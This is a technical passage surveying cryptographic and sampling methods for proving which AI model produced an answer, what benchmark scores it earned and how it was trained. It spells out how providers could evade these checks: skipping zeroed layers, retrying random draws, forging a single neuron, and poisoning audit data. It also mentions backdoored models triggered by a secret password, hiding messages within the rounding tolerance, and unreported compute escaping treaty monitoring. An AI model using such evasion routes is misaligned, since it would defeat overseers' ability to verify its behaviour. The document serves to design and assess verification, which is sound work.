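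FlashProve-Next's proofs are quick to verify but still slow to generate. It takes 450 seconds to prove a sample of the work of a model with 0.6 billion weights, while Sable proves all the work of a model 50 times larger in less than a quarter of that time. Song's design has to hide more, including the system prompt (the provider's instructions to the model).

### What the lower overheads depend on

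Sanjaya and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1,560 times for zkGPT, which took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine computed in 94.55 milliseconds. Solberg reports a lower overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

These ratios depend on how efficiently the ordinary model runs. Solberg compares Sable with Sable's own software for running the integer model. Sable's overhead is a factor of about 90 when compared with standard software, which runs the model faster using 8-bit floating-point numbers. For another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead appears to be a factor of only 17 to 21, mainly because Sable's software generates that model's text unusually slowly. FlashProve's figure uses efficient software as the baseline,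 so the two systems have similar overheads when measured in a similar way.

The relative overhead of proving also falls when the model writes more of the text. In Sable's tests the model read a long prompt and wrote only 16 tokens, and a GPU reads a prompt much faster than it writes. The prover can process the finished text all at once, so proving takes about the same time however the text is split between prompt and answer. If the model had written nearly all of the 4,096 tokens for a single user, at Sable's 37 milliseconds each, writing them would have taken about two and a half minutes, longer than the proof. A busy server writes for many users at once, which raises the overhead again.

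FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second includes the tokens of the prompt. By default, according to Solberg, a FlashProve proof takes a text of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only that the next token is the model's top choice. Proving a batch of 24 such texts takes about 221 seconds, or about nine seconds of GPU time per checked token. Proving a single text by itself takes 58.8 seconds, as Merbaum and colleagues also note. Proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take more than an hour, even at the batch rate. An optional mode checks all the tokens of a stored answer in one proof, but by a looser standard than whether each was the top choice.

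Both systems also need a lot of ordinary memory. FlashProve uses about 290 GB and Sable up to 188 GB. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is too low for most documents. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens but ran out of GPU memory at 32,768. Sable is also less efficient for models that use only some of their weights for each token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it needs 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds per weight in use, compared with 0.56 for FlashProve on its much larger model.

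### How a proof can leak the weights

Sable is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal some information about the weights. In the toy sumcheck, the verifier learned one small fact about them, that the weight formula gives 12 at the point (5, 3). A real proof reveals many such facts. Every Sable proof opens 153 random places out of about 4.2 million in each block of weights, and half of the places are enough to reconstruct the block. Solberg calculates that someone who collects about 19,000 proofs could recover the entire model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. The hospital may still want to know whether the host ran the full version of such a model or a cheaper one.

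FlashProve avoids the leak by mixing random values into the data before committing to it, which hides the weights. But each commitment supports only about 16 million requests. A popular service could reach that limit quickly and would then have to publish a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes to compute. Because the new commitment would use fresh random values, outsiders could not tell whether it contained the same weights. The provider would have to prove that the weights were the same, or an auditor would have to confirm it.

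FlashProve gives a Lean proof that its protocol is sound and hides what it should, but it only tests the software that carries out the protocol. Many cryptographic systems fail because of implementation mistakes, so a flaw is more likely in the software than in the protocol. The attacks on lattice encryption don't apply to these systems. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, while NanoZK relies on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

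### The exact statement

Let c be the published commitment, x the prompt, y the answer and r the random seed that the software used to pick tokens. F is the declared procedure, including the model's architecture, its lookup tables and every rounding rule. An exact proof such as Sable's establishes that

there are weights w such that c is a commitment to w, and F(w, x, r) = y.

A proof that an answer came from a committed model does not show whether that model is capable or safe. A provider could commit to a poor model, advertise it as a good one and still produce valid proofs.

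The proof also doesn't show that the model takes as much computation to run as the provider claims. A provider could declare an architecture with 64 layers and set all the weights in half of them to zero. In a typical language model, each layer adds its result to the values it received, so a layer of zeros changes nothing and the provider can skip it. The answers would still match the commitment, but customers would be paying for 64 layers when the provider ran only 32. An auditor could discover this by inspecting the weights, or might notice it in the model's test scores.

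To tie the proof to the model an auditor tested, the hospital should get the commitment from the auditor or a public register, never from the server that sends the answer. Solberg requires the same for F. A server that supplies its own lookup tables could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. Anyone can recompute the commitment and F for a model with public weights.

The statement must also specify where the answer ends. Otherwise, the first half of a correct answer would pass, and a provider could drop a warning from the end of a medical summary. Sable proves that the model stopped by itself or reached the agreed maximum length. In FlashProve, a truncated answer passes as a shorter answer.

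FlashProve-Next proves something weaker, because it checks only a sample. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song reasons that common ways of cheating, such as using a smaller model, affect far more than half of the computation. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also describes an unusual way to cheat, in which the provider zeroes out the early part of the text above a certain layer. This could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, and FlashProve-Next is not designed to prevent it.

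### Differences between the proved model and the ordinary one

The integer model used in a proof differs slightly from the model the developer trained. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first in only 86.3% of cases on Wikipedia text, and that the integer version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. The integer version did almost as well on complete tasks, scoring 81.8% against the original's 83.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam and 88.0% against 88.6% on school mathematics problems. For FlashProve, the top-ranked token differed from the original model's in 6.8% of cases on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

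A provider therefore cannot answer with the ordinary model and prove the answer with the integer one. If each token had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, fewer than one in a million 100-token answers would match at every token. Real answers are often more predictable than Wikipedia text, but a long one would still probably differ somewhere. To use Sable, the provider has to serve the integer model to its customers, and the auditor has to test that model too.

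Greater precision would narrow the gap but slow down proving. Solberg found that storing two of the quantities in attention with 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the gap in perplexity, but estimates that proofs would take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that rounding the values computed during a run reduces quality more than rounding the weights. In several large models, the table for one inverse square root caused much of the loss, and enlarging only that table restored most of the quality. Wang's tables hardly changed perplexity, but the models tested were small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

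Song instead proposes leaving the ordinary model unchanged and proving that each sampled step is within a small tolerance of the exact result. Each check starts from the values the model actually used, so rounding errors do not build up from one step to the next. In about 3.8 million checks of honest runs on five models, none fell outside the tolerance. But a provider can exploit the tolerance, for instance by skipping the parts of attention that barely affect the result. In the best case for the cheater, this saved 12 to 15% of the computation on texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000. An additional check reduced these savings to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%.

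Song also points out that a failed proof can leak information. If an honest provider cannot produce a proof because its ordinary model and its integer model disagree, the failure reveals something about the hidden values that caused it. Someone who sends enough prompts could learn from the pattern of failures. Sable has a related problem, since its integer model is undefined when an intermediate value leaves the permitted range, and the prover then has to abort. If the weights are public, the user can at least rerun the model to check that a value really did leave the range.

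### Who picks the random numbers

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is below 0.6. If the server can choose the number instead, it can answer "no" every time and still follow the rule.

Sable takes this choice away from the server. The user sends a random number with the prompt, and the software hashes it together with the prompt, the commitment and the settings to get the seed for all later draws. Proving these draws adds 304 lookups to the other 108 billion. The server can still refuse to answer until a user's random number produces a reply its operator wants, so users should count refusals. FlashProve does not check random sampling. Its default mode works for a model that always picks the most likely token, which most chat services don't do.

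### Who sees the prompt

The prover still reads the prompt in all these systems. Wang says NanoZK could be combined with FHE or MPC to hide it, but the prover would then have to prove the encrypted computation, which is much slower.

Some systems can still hide the prompt from other people. In NanoZK, an auditor may see only a commitment to the prompt, which would let a regulator check an answer about a patient without reading the patient's file. In Sable, the verifier needs the whole text, including any system prompt, because if the beginning were hidden, the proof would be about a different prompt. FlashProve-Next would let the provider commit to its system prompt and keep it secret, along with the model's hidden reasoning.

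Proving several requests together saves money but can reduce privacy. Anyone who checks a Sable proof for a batch needs every prompt and answer in it, so a company that combined the hospital's request with another customer's would have to show each of them the other's text.

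## Proving test scores and training history without showing the weights

A proof for a single answer shows the hospital which model wrote it, but not whether the model is any good. The hospital would want a test score to judge that, but a developer that keeps its weights secret can publish any score it likes. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that the developer prove its model's answer to every question in a test. Each proof contains the same hash of the weights, so the developer cannot switch to a better model for the hard questions. If proofs for later answers also contain this hash, customers know they are getting the model that earned the score. South and colleagues compare the fraud they want to prevent to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A vendor could tune a model for safety, report its safety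 scores, and then serve a version without the tuning because it performs better.

### From single proofs to a benchmark score

The simplest method is to publish all the proofs together. Anyone can then check them, count the right answers, and work out results that the developer did not advertise. For example, a face recognition model that is right for 90% of 1,000 people might be right for 95% of a group of 900 and only 45% of the other 100. But competitors could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer can make one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the total. This hides the individual answers from competitors, but it also prevents outsiders from finding differences in accuracy between groups.

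The extra proof is harder to make when scoring requires a long computation. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the score depends on whether the code the model writes works. To hide that code, a developer would also have to prove what happened when it ran.

South and colleagues tried their method on several kinds of small models. The proving key in the table is a file that the prover needs for every proof, and its size was the main limit on model size.

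| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of text model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.1 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

The language model was the slowest because it performs more operations, even though the image generator has four times as many weights. Each token needed its own proof, which took 46 minutes. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. South and colleagues ran the model on only a sample of HumanEval.

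Since then, nobody appears to have published a proved benchmark score for a larger language model, even though FlashProve can prove single outputs of a model with 400 billion weights. Solberg gives exam scores for the integer models that Sable uses, but these seem to come from runs without proofs.

### What a proved test would cost in 2026

Suppose an auditor wants proofs for 1,000 questions, each 500 tokens long including the answer. Sable takes 22.6 milliseconds per token for one 4,096-token text and a model with 32 billion weights. At that speed, the audit's 500,000 tokens would take about 3.1 hours on one GPU and cost about $8. This assumes that Sable can process many short texts together as efficiently as one long text.

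The same test would cost more for a model that reasons at length. At 10,000 tokens per question, it would take just under three days and cost less than $200.

However, Sable's proofs leak the weights, so it suits only public models. An auditor with a GPU could test those with much less computation by running them, so the proofs help people who cannot run the models themselves.

FlashProve is the better guide when the weights are secret. By default it checks one token per text, which is enough for multiple-choice questions. Proving the answers to 1,000 questions, in 42 batches of up to 24, would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The auditor would need about 20 seconds to check each proof, or over five hours for all 1,000, though several machines could share the work.

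Written answers take much more computation in this mode. If half of the 500 tokens belong to the answer, the developer needs 250,000 checked tokens, which would take about 27 days on one H100. Spreading the work over 100 GPUs could cut that to less than seven hours. FlashProve's looser check of whole answers would take less computation.

These are estimates from published speeds, and nobody has reported such an audit. They suggest that computation is no longer the main obstacle to proving a multiple-choice score, even for a large model; it matters more whether the score is meaningful.

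### How a developer can prepare for a known test

If the developer knows the test questions before it commits to the weights, it can train the model on those questions. The proofs will still be valid, because the model does give the answers recorded in them.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how misleading a proved score can be. They built a model that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy on the known test data but scored less than 30% on new data of the same kind. They obtained similar gaps for fairness and for a privacy guarantee. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose the attack. Six of the nine published audit schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes works as intended, but it certifies the model's behaviour only on the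 audit data.

A developer can also inflate a model's score without training it on the questions, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose it has 20 versions that would each answer half of all such questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts each score by about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about three points too high on average. A public register of every attempt would expose this.

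The test questions are hard to keep secret because the prover has to read them to run the model. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, for which the developer publishes only a hash of the questions. This hides the questions from the public but not from the developer, and outsiders learn little from the score until they know something about the questions. Running the test inside protected hardware can hide them from the developer too, if everyone trusts the chip. With a proof alone, an auditor can keep the questions secret only until the test begins. After that, the developer can train its next model on them.

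### Questions chosen after the commitment

The auditor can prevent the developer from preparing for particular questions by choosing them after the developer has committed to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a protocol for language models. The auditor first announces what it will measure and which results it will accept. The developer then commits to the weights and fixes the calculation that it will have to prove. After that, the auditor sends the test texts, and the developer proves the result.

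The usual measure is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

loss = −Σ ln p(next token).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens of a text, its total loss on them is ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8, or about 4.16. The same method can be used to check fairness by comparing the losses on texts about two groups of people. An unusually low loss on a particular text suggests, but does not prove, that the model memorised it in training.

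One challenge covers a text of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues report that proving one on an A100 GPU takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Committing to the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer has to do this only once. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. At these speeds, proving 1,000 challenges would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and 36 hours for the largest.

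These times are less reliable than those for Sable because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results. They did not time a complete proof of a real model's loss, which could take longer.

The system proves how well the finished model does on the auditor's texts. It does not prove or sample any training step, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The computation required therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof cannot show which data the developer used.

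Luck and colleagues recommend the same order of events, because the test data have to be independent of both the model and its training data. They also think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses questions that the developer has largely seen. The auditor therefore needs a steady supply of new questions, and writing them could easily cost more than the proofs. The auditor also has to be honest, since it could leak the questions in advance or pick unusually easy ones. To guard against suspicion that it picked easy ones, it could commit to a large pool of questions beforehand and use a public random number to choose among them.

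### What a true score says about other inputs

If the questions are a random sample from some larger set, and the auditor draws them after the commitment, the score is evidence about the whole set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of questions needed for a score that is off by at most ε, except with probability δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With 1,000 questions, the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the model's true success rate on the whole set, with 95% confidence. Halving that margin requires four times as many questions.

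This is good enough for comparing the general quality of two models, but not for ruling out rare failures. If a model passes all 1,000 safety questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures a day in a service that gets a million similar requests daily. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password would almost certainly pass, because random questions would not contain the password.

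The result also applies only to the kind of question tested. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on biomedical text reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would have recorded an improvement. Choosing the questions late does not solve this problem, because the developer knows what kind of text to expect and can train for it.

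The choice of measure can also mislead. Liang and colleagues suggest measuring safety by the loss on texts in which a model refuses a harmful request. A low loss means the model gives the refusal a high probability. But if that probability is 99% and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will give a different response about once in 100 requests.

### Proving facts about hidden training data

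*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a system designed to answer questions about how a developer made a model, such as whether they trained it on a photographer's pictures. ZkAudit keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.

The developer first commits to every training example. A public source of random numbers then sets their order in training, because a developer who controls the order could plant hidden behaviour in the model. For each training step, the developer proves that it ran the model on the right examples, correctly computed the change to each weight, and applied those changes. At the end, it publishes a commitment to the final weights.

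An auditor can request any calculation on the committed data and weights, even one chosen after training, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. Without a proof that the weights came from training on the committed data, a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several audits:

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
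|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly a recommender system ranks a film compared with a random sample of others | $0.42 for 600 samples, $10.59 for 14,979 |
| Copyright | That no training image resembles a given work, by an agreed measure | $108 for about 1,000 images |
| Demographics | Summary statistics about the people or items in the data | Same as copyright |
| Counterfactual | How the recommendations change if the training changes | $8,456 |

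The two sample sizes in the censorship audit come from Hoeffding's inequality. With 90% confidence, the smaller sample gives the film's rank to within five percentage points and the larger to within one. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

The low prices exclude the proof of training. In the counterfactual audit, the developer must train the recommender twice and prove both runs. This accounts for most of the audit's cost, so one proved run costs roughly $4,200. The developer pays this once, and later audits can reuse the proof.

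Generating a proof of a training step takes a long time even for small models. For an image network with about 3.5 million weights, it took 328 seconds per image at the highest precision. The proof requires integer arithmetic, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three image datasets.

ZkAudit allows training to start from a public model that someone else has already trained, but the copyright audit does not cover that model's training data. If the photographer's pictures were in that data, the developer could still truthfully prove that none of its own training images resembled them.

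ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data either. The attack by Luck and colleagues works even if the developer trains the model honestly on data it has manipulated, so a proof of training would still be valid. An outside authority could instead certify the data. In *ZKPROV* (2025), the authority signs a description of the dataset, and the developer proves that the model's answers come from a model linked to that description. This protects against poisoning only to the extent that the authority's inspection detects it.

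### From one training step to a whole run

For language models, researchers have so far proved steps of fine-tuning, mostly with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is much less to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) was the first system to prove LoRA fine-tuning for large language models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights.

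*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one training step takes 16.8 seconds in its less compute-intensive setting, with texts of 2,048 tokens. Its method can combine 10,000 of these proofs into one certificate in under nine minutes. Producing the proofs one after another would take about 47 hours, which a developer might accept for a medical or legal model. But the certificate covers only the fine-tuning, and the model learned most of what it can do before that.

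Proving the original training of a leading model with these methods would be far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that it would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. They propose that the developer instead commit to intermediate results throughout the run and prove only the steps that an auditor picks at random. They expect this to add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built a working prototype yet, and they think one is about three years away.

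Proofs of sampled steps are weaker evidence than a proof of the whole run. A complete proof shows that every step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If an auditor checks only a sample, every checked step could be genuine even though the run as a whole is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could present pieces of different training runs as one.

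Sampling can also miss a small number of bad steps. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 random steps in a run of a million. If the developer faked 1% of the steps, the auditor will almost certainly find at least one. If the developer trained on forbidden data for only ten steps, the auditor has about a 1% chance of checking any of them.

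## Checking a random part of the computation

Checking random steps also works for single answers, and it takes far less computation than proving the whole run. The provider commits to every intermediate value it computed while producing an answer. The verifier then chooses a few of those values at random and asks the provider to open them. A provider that ran the wrong calculation escapes detection only if the random sample misses the incorrect steps.

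### Following a random path back to the prompt

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to individual neurons. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and for each answer the provider sends a commitment to the values of all the neurons. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider opens the committed values of that neuron and the neurons that feed into it, along with the weights on those connections, and the verifier recomputes the neuron's value. The verifier then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until the path reaches the prompt.

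Suppose the prompt is the numbers 2 and 3. Neuron A adds them and gets 5, neuron B computes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, and the output is A + 2B = 19. A provider wants to claim that the output is 21. If it changes only the output, the check fails, because 5 + 14 is not 21. If it also changes B to 8, the output check passes, since 5 + 16 = 21. But the prompt gives B = 7, so the verifier will notice the change if the path goes through B, which happens half the time. The verifier knows the prompt, so the provider cannot change that too.

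Checking a path is more complicated than checking isolated neurons from all over the model, but a path crosses every layer and ties the answer to the prompt. Crossing every layer matters because Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between two models show up mostly in the late layers. When they compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. A random check in an early layer would therefore usually pass even if the answer came from the wrong model.

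Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds on a consumer GPU. The proof was about 3.4 MB, and checking it took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run and 2.36 seconds to verify it, but its proofs are much smaller.

### What the path test can miss

Each proof reveals some of the model's weights to the verifier. The published sizes imply that one proof reveals up to about 800,000 of the 7 billion weights. At that rate, around 9,000 proofs would reveal as many weights as the model has, though many would be repeats. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the revealed values behind a zero-knowledge proof that covers only the path. That should take much less computation than proving the whole run, but they have not built it.

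The tested guarantee is also narrow, covering only a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to the values that model really produced. The evidence for language models comes from one pair of models and 25 texts. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge intermediate values that would fit the committed weights, but no attempt came close in millions of simulated paths.

However, the gaps they measured differ somewhat from those a verifier would see. They fed both models' values through the same honest weights and compared the results, but a verifier can only check whether the opened values agree with each other. If two models differ in only one layer, the values in all later layers will differ too, but only the checks at that layer will fail.

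A provider can also concentrate the forgery in one neuron, like neuron B in the example. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through that neuron. The verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it, and by then it would have checked about 95% of the neurons in that layer. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary false outputs of language models as an open problem. Their test could expose a host that serves the hospital a cheaper model, but it is much less likely to catch one that changes a single dose in a summary.

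*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a related scheme in which the provider commits to the values passed between the model's blocks. Producing a proof takes 98.6 milliseconds and verifying one takes 12. This scheme does not prove that the whole run was correct either.

### Proving a few chunks of a 70-billion-weight model

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) samples larger pieces and requires a cryptographic proof of the arithmetic inside them. It divides a run into chunks, about two per layer. The provider first seals the run by committing to the values at every boundary between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share the commitment at their boundary, so the provider cannot use different values on the two sides. A random draw then decides which chunks the provider must prove. The provider must always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

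For Llama-2-70B there were 163 chunks, of which Lim and Yong proved three random ones and the two ends. The proof was 4.34 MiB.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Prepare the model and commit to its weights (once per model) | 5.4 hours |
| Run the integer version of the model | 48,706 s (13.5 hours) |
| Seal all 163 chunks and prove five | 1,259 s (21 minutes) |
| Verify the proof, without the weights | 46.3 s |

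These times come from a single run on a machine with 2 TB of memory and no GPU, and the text could be at most eight tokens long. Most of the paper's other timings are also single measurements. Lim and Yong did not prove all 163 chunks and decline to estimate how long that would take. They did prove all 47 chunks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, in 1,256 seconds. Proving seven of them took 277 seconds.

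Some of the paper's figures were calculated rather than measured. Proving twelve TinyLlama requests together took 182 seconds, which Lim and Yong describe as 6.5 times faster than proving them separately. They estimated the time for separate proofs by multiplying the time for one by twelve, instead of running all twelve. The detection rates for the 70-billion-weight model also come from a formula.

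The prototype is not ready for secret models or real disputes. It does not hide the weights, and it uses test parameters that might let whoever generated them forge proofs. Both authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to deploy the protocol.

If exactly one of the 161 chunks between the ends is false, three random picks have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. With eight false chunks and 20 picks, the chance of picking at least one false chunk is about 66%. A provider that used the wrong weights throughout would make nearly every chunk false, so even a few picks would almost certainly expose it.

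### How repeated checks add up

A low chance of detection may be enough if a provider cheats regularly. If one check catches the cheating with probability p, then k independent checks catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each check has a p = 0.05 chance of catching the cheating, the chance that all k = 60 checks miss it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the provider is caught about 95% of the time. At Lim and Yong's p = 3/161, reaching 95% takes 160 checks. These have to be separate checks of the same kind of cheating. If the provider forges a single answer and nobody audits it again, there is only one chance to catch it.

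The formula fails when the checks are not independent. For example, when a provider proves twelve requests together, all twelve share one random draw of chunks. Sixty requests in five such batches get only five draws, and at p = 0.05 the chance of detection falls from 95% to 23%.

Retrying is a more serious problem. If the random choice depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can forge a value, see which chunks it would have to prove, and start again until the forged chunk isn't among them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for GPT-2. With one false chunk in the 70-billion-weight setting, a provider would need 1.02 attempts on average. The random choice therefore has to come from a source outside the provider, after the provider has committed, and the auditor must accept only one commitment per request.

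A designer can also take enough samples that retrying is very unlikely to work. Song's default of 315 samples allows for a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts. A mode with an outside random number, a lower limit on attempts and a less strict error target needs only 153.

More checks do not help if a forgery passes every one of them. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Zamir in which small deviations in each layer, all within the permitted error, lead a network to a different final result. In that case p is zero, so the combined chance of detection is also zero.

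Even independent checks deter a provider only if the penalty is large enough. At a detection rate of 3/161, deterring a provider that cares only about money takes a penalty about 54 times what it gains by cheating, if the auditor checks every answer. If the auditor checks one answer in ten, the penalty must be 537 times the gain.

### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can skip the proofs and re-run a random sample of answers on trusted machines. Checking an answer is quicker than producing it because the text is already written. But results can differ even when no one has cheated. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

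The method also works when the software picks tokens at random. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, so both add the same random numbers to the tokens' scores and pick the token with the highest total. More than 98% of tokens then match. Where they differ, the auditor checks how far the provider's token is below the highest total. If the auditor's totals are 5.00 for "yes" and 4.99 for "no", a provider that wrote "no" may have rounded differently. A token with a total of 1.00 would be much harder to explain by rounding.

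In tests on three models, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a version with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For one model, the standard score could not reliably detect a slightly higher randomness setting when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

The provider can make checking faster by recording a fingerprint, a short summary of the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes fingerprints that take up less than a thousandth of the space of the full values, and reports that they exposed every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. But Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as lower precision. In their tests, the same fingerprints worked well with detectors calibrated for each model. Their own fingerprints detected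 4-bit weights from only two tokens.

A fingerprint shows only that a set of internal values matches a text. A provider could write any text, run it through the right model and submit a genuine fingerprint. Checking the tokens against a shared seed detects this.

Any tolerance for rounding also leaves a provider some room to hide messages in its answers or do unreported work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor often doesn't need this tolerance. The rounding depends on the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is split across chips, and the number of requests processed together. When all of these were fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

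Cankaya also built an emulator that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs exactly for parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The auditor therefore does not need the provider's type of chip and can use the rounding errors as evidence of what the provider ran. For example, secretly adding a request to a batch often changes the last digits of the other requests' results. So far the emulator covers only NVIDIA chips and models that use all their weights for every token.

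The auditor's workload depends on how rare the cheating is, but very little on how many answers the provider produces. If 0.1% of the provider's records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with 96% probability. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 texts in a day. Emulating the rounding would multiply the work by ten or more.

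The hospital cannot use any of these methods on a model with secret weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes re-running selected blocks inside a TEE, so that a customer can check them without seeing the weights. But the customer then has to trust the chip maker again.

Users of open models can already test a provider by asking it to always pick the highest-scoring token, which requires no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could recognise these requests and use the right model only for them.

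### Two servers, one of them honest

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol that does not depend on sampling, in which two servers run the same committed model on the same prompt. If their answers differ, a referee finds out which one is right without running the model.

The servers agree on an order for all the neurons that puts each one after the neurons that feed into it. Each server then commits to a list with one entry per neuron, and each entry contains the neuron's value and a hash of all the earlier values. If two servers' entries for the same neuron match, all the earlier values match too, because nobody can feasibly find two different lists of values with the same hash.

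The referee searches for the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose there are 16 entries and the servers first disagree at entry 11. The referee compares entry 8, which matches, so the disagreement starts later. It then finds that entry 12 differs, entry 10 matches and entry 11 differs. The servers therefore agree on everything that feeds into neuron 11 but not on its value. The referee opens the weights for that one neuron, recomputes it and accepts the answer of the server that got it right. The commitment in the Llama-2-7B test covered about 50 million values, and a search through that many would take 26 rounds.

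The referee will accept the right answer as long as one server is honest, even if the other forged only a single neuron. The referee also sees far fewer weights than in the path test. But the customer has to pay for two runs, and the developer has to give its weights to both servers. If both servers return the same wrong answer, as they might if one company runs them, the referee won't catch the error because there is no dispute to settle.

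The comparison also has to be exact, so two honest servers with different chips could disagree because of a rounding error. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the order of every addition or run an integer version of the model.

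## Using these proofs to enforce rules and agreements

A customer uses a proof to check an answer they have received, but a regulator, or a state that has signed a treaty, wants to know that a data centre runs only approved models. Even perfect proofs cannot show this. If an operator proves that an approved model wrote a million answers, the regulator still learns nothing about any computation the operator never reported. Better soundness does not close this completeness gap, because every proof can be true while the record as a whole is misleading.

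### A data centre that proves 90% of its capacity

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips. For one month, its operator provides valid proofs of enough work by approved models to keep 9,000 of them busy. The other 1,000 chips may have been idle, under repair or running something forbidden, and the proofs would look the same in each case.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 1,000 chips do 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24, about a quarter of what it took to train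 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The unexplained chips would pass the lower limit in seven hours and the upper one in 29 days. They could also run about 60 copies of an unapproved model with a trillion one-byte weights, since 16 H100s have enough memory for one copy.

If the operator proved 99% instead, the remaining 100 chips would still pass the lower limit in three days but would need more than nine months to reach the upper one.

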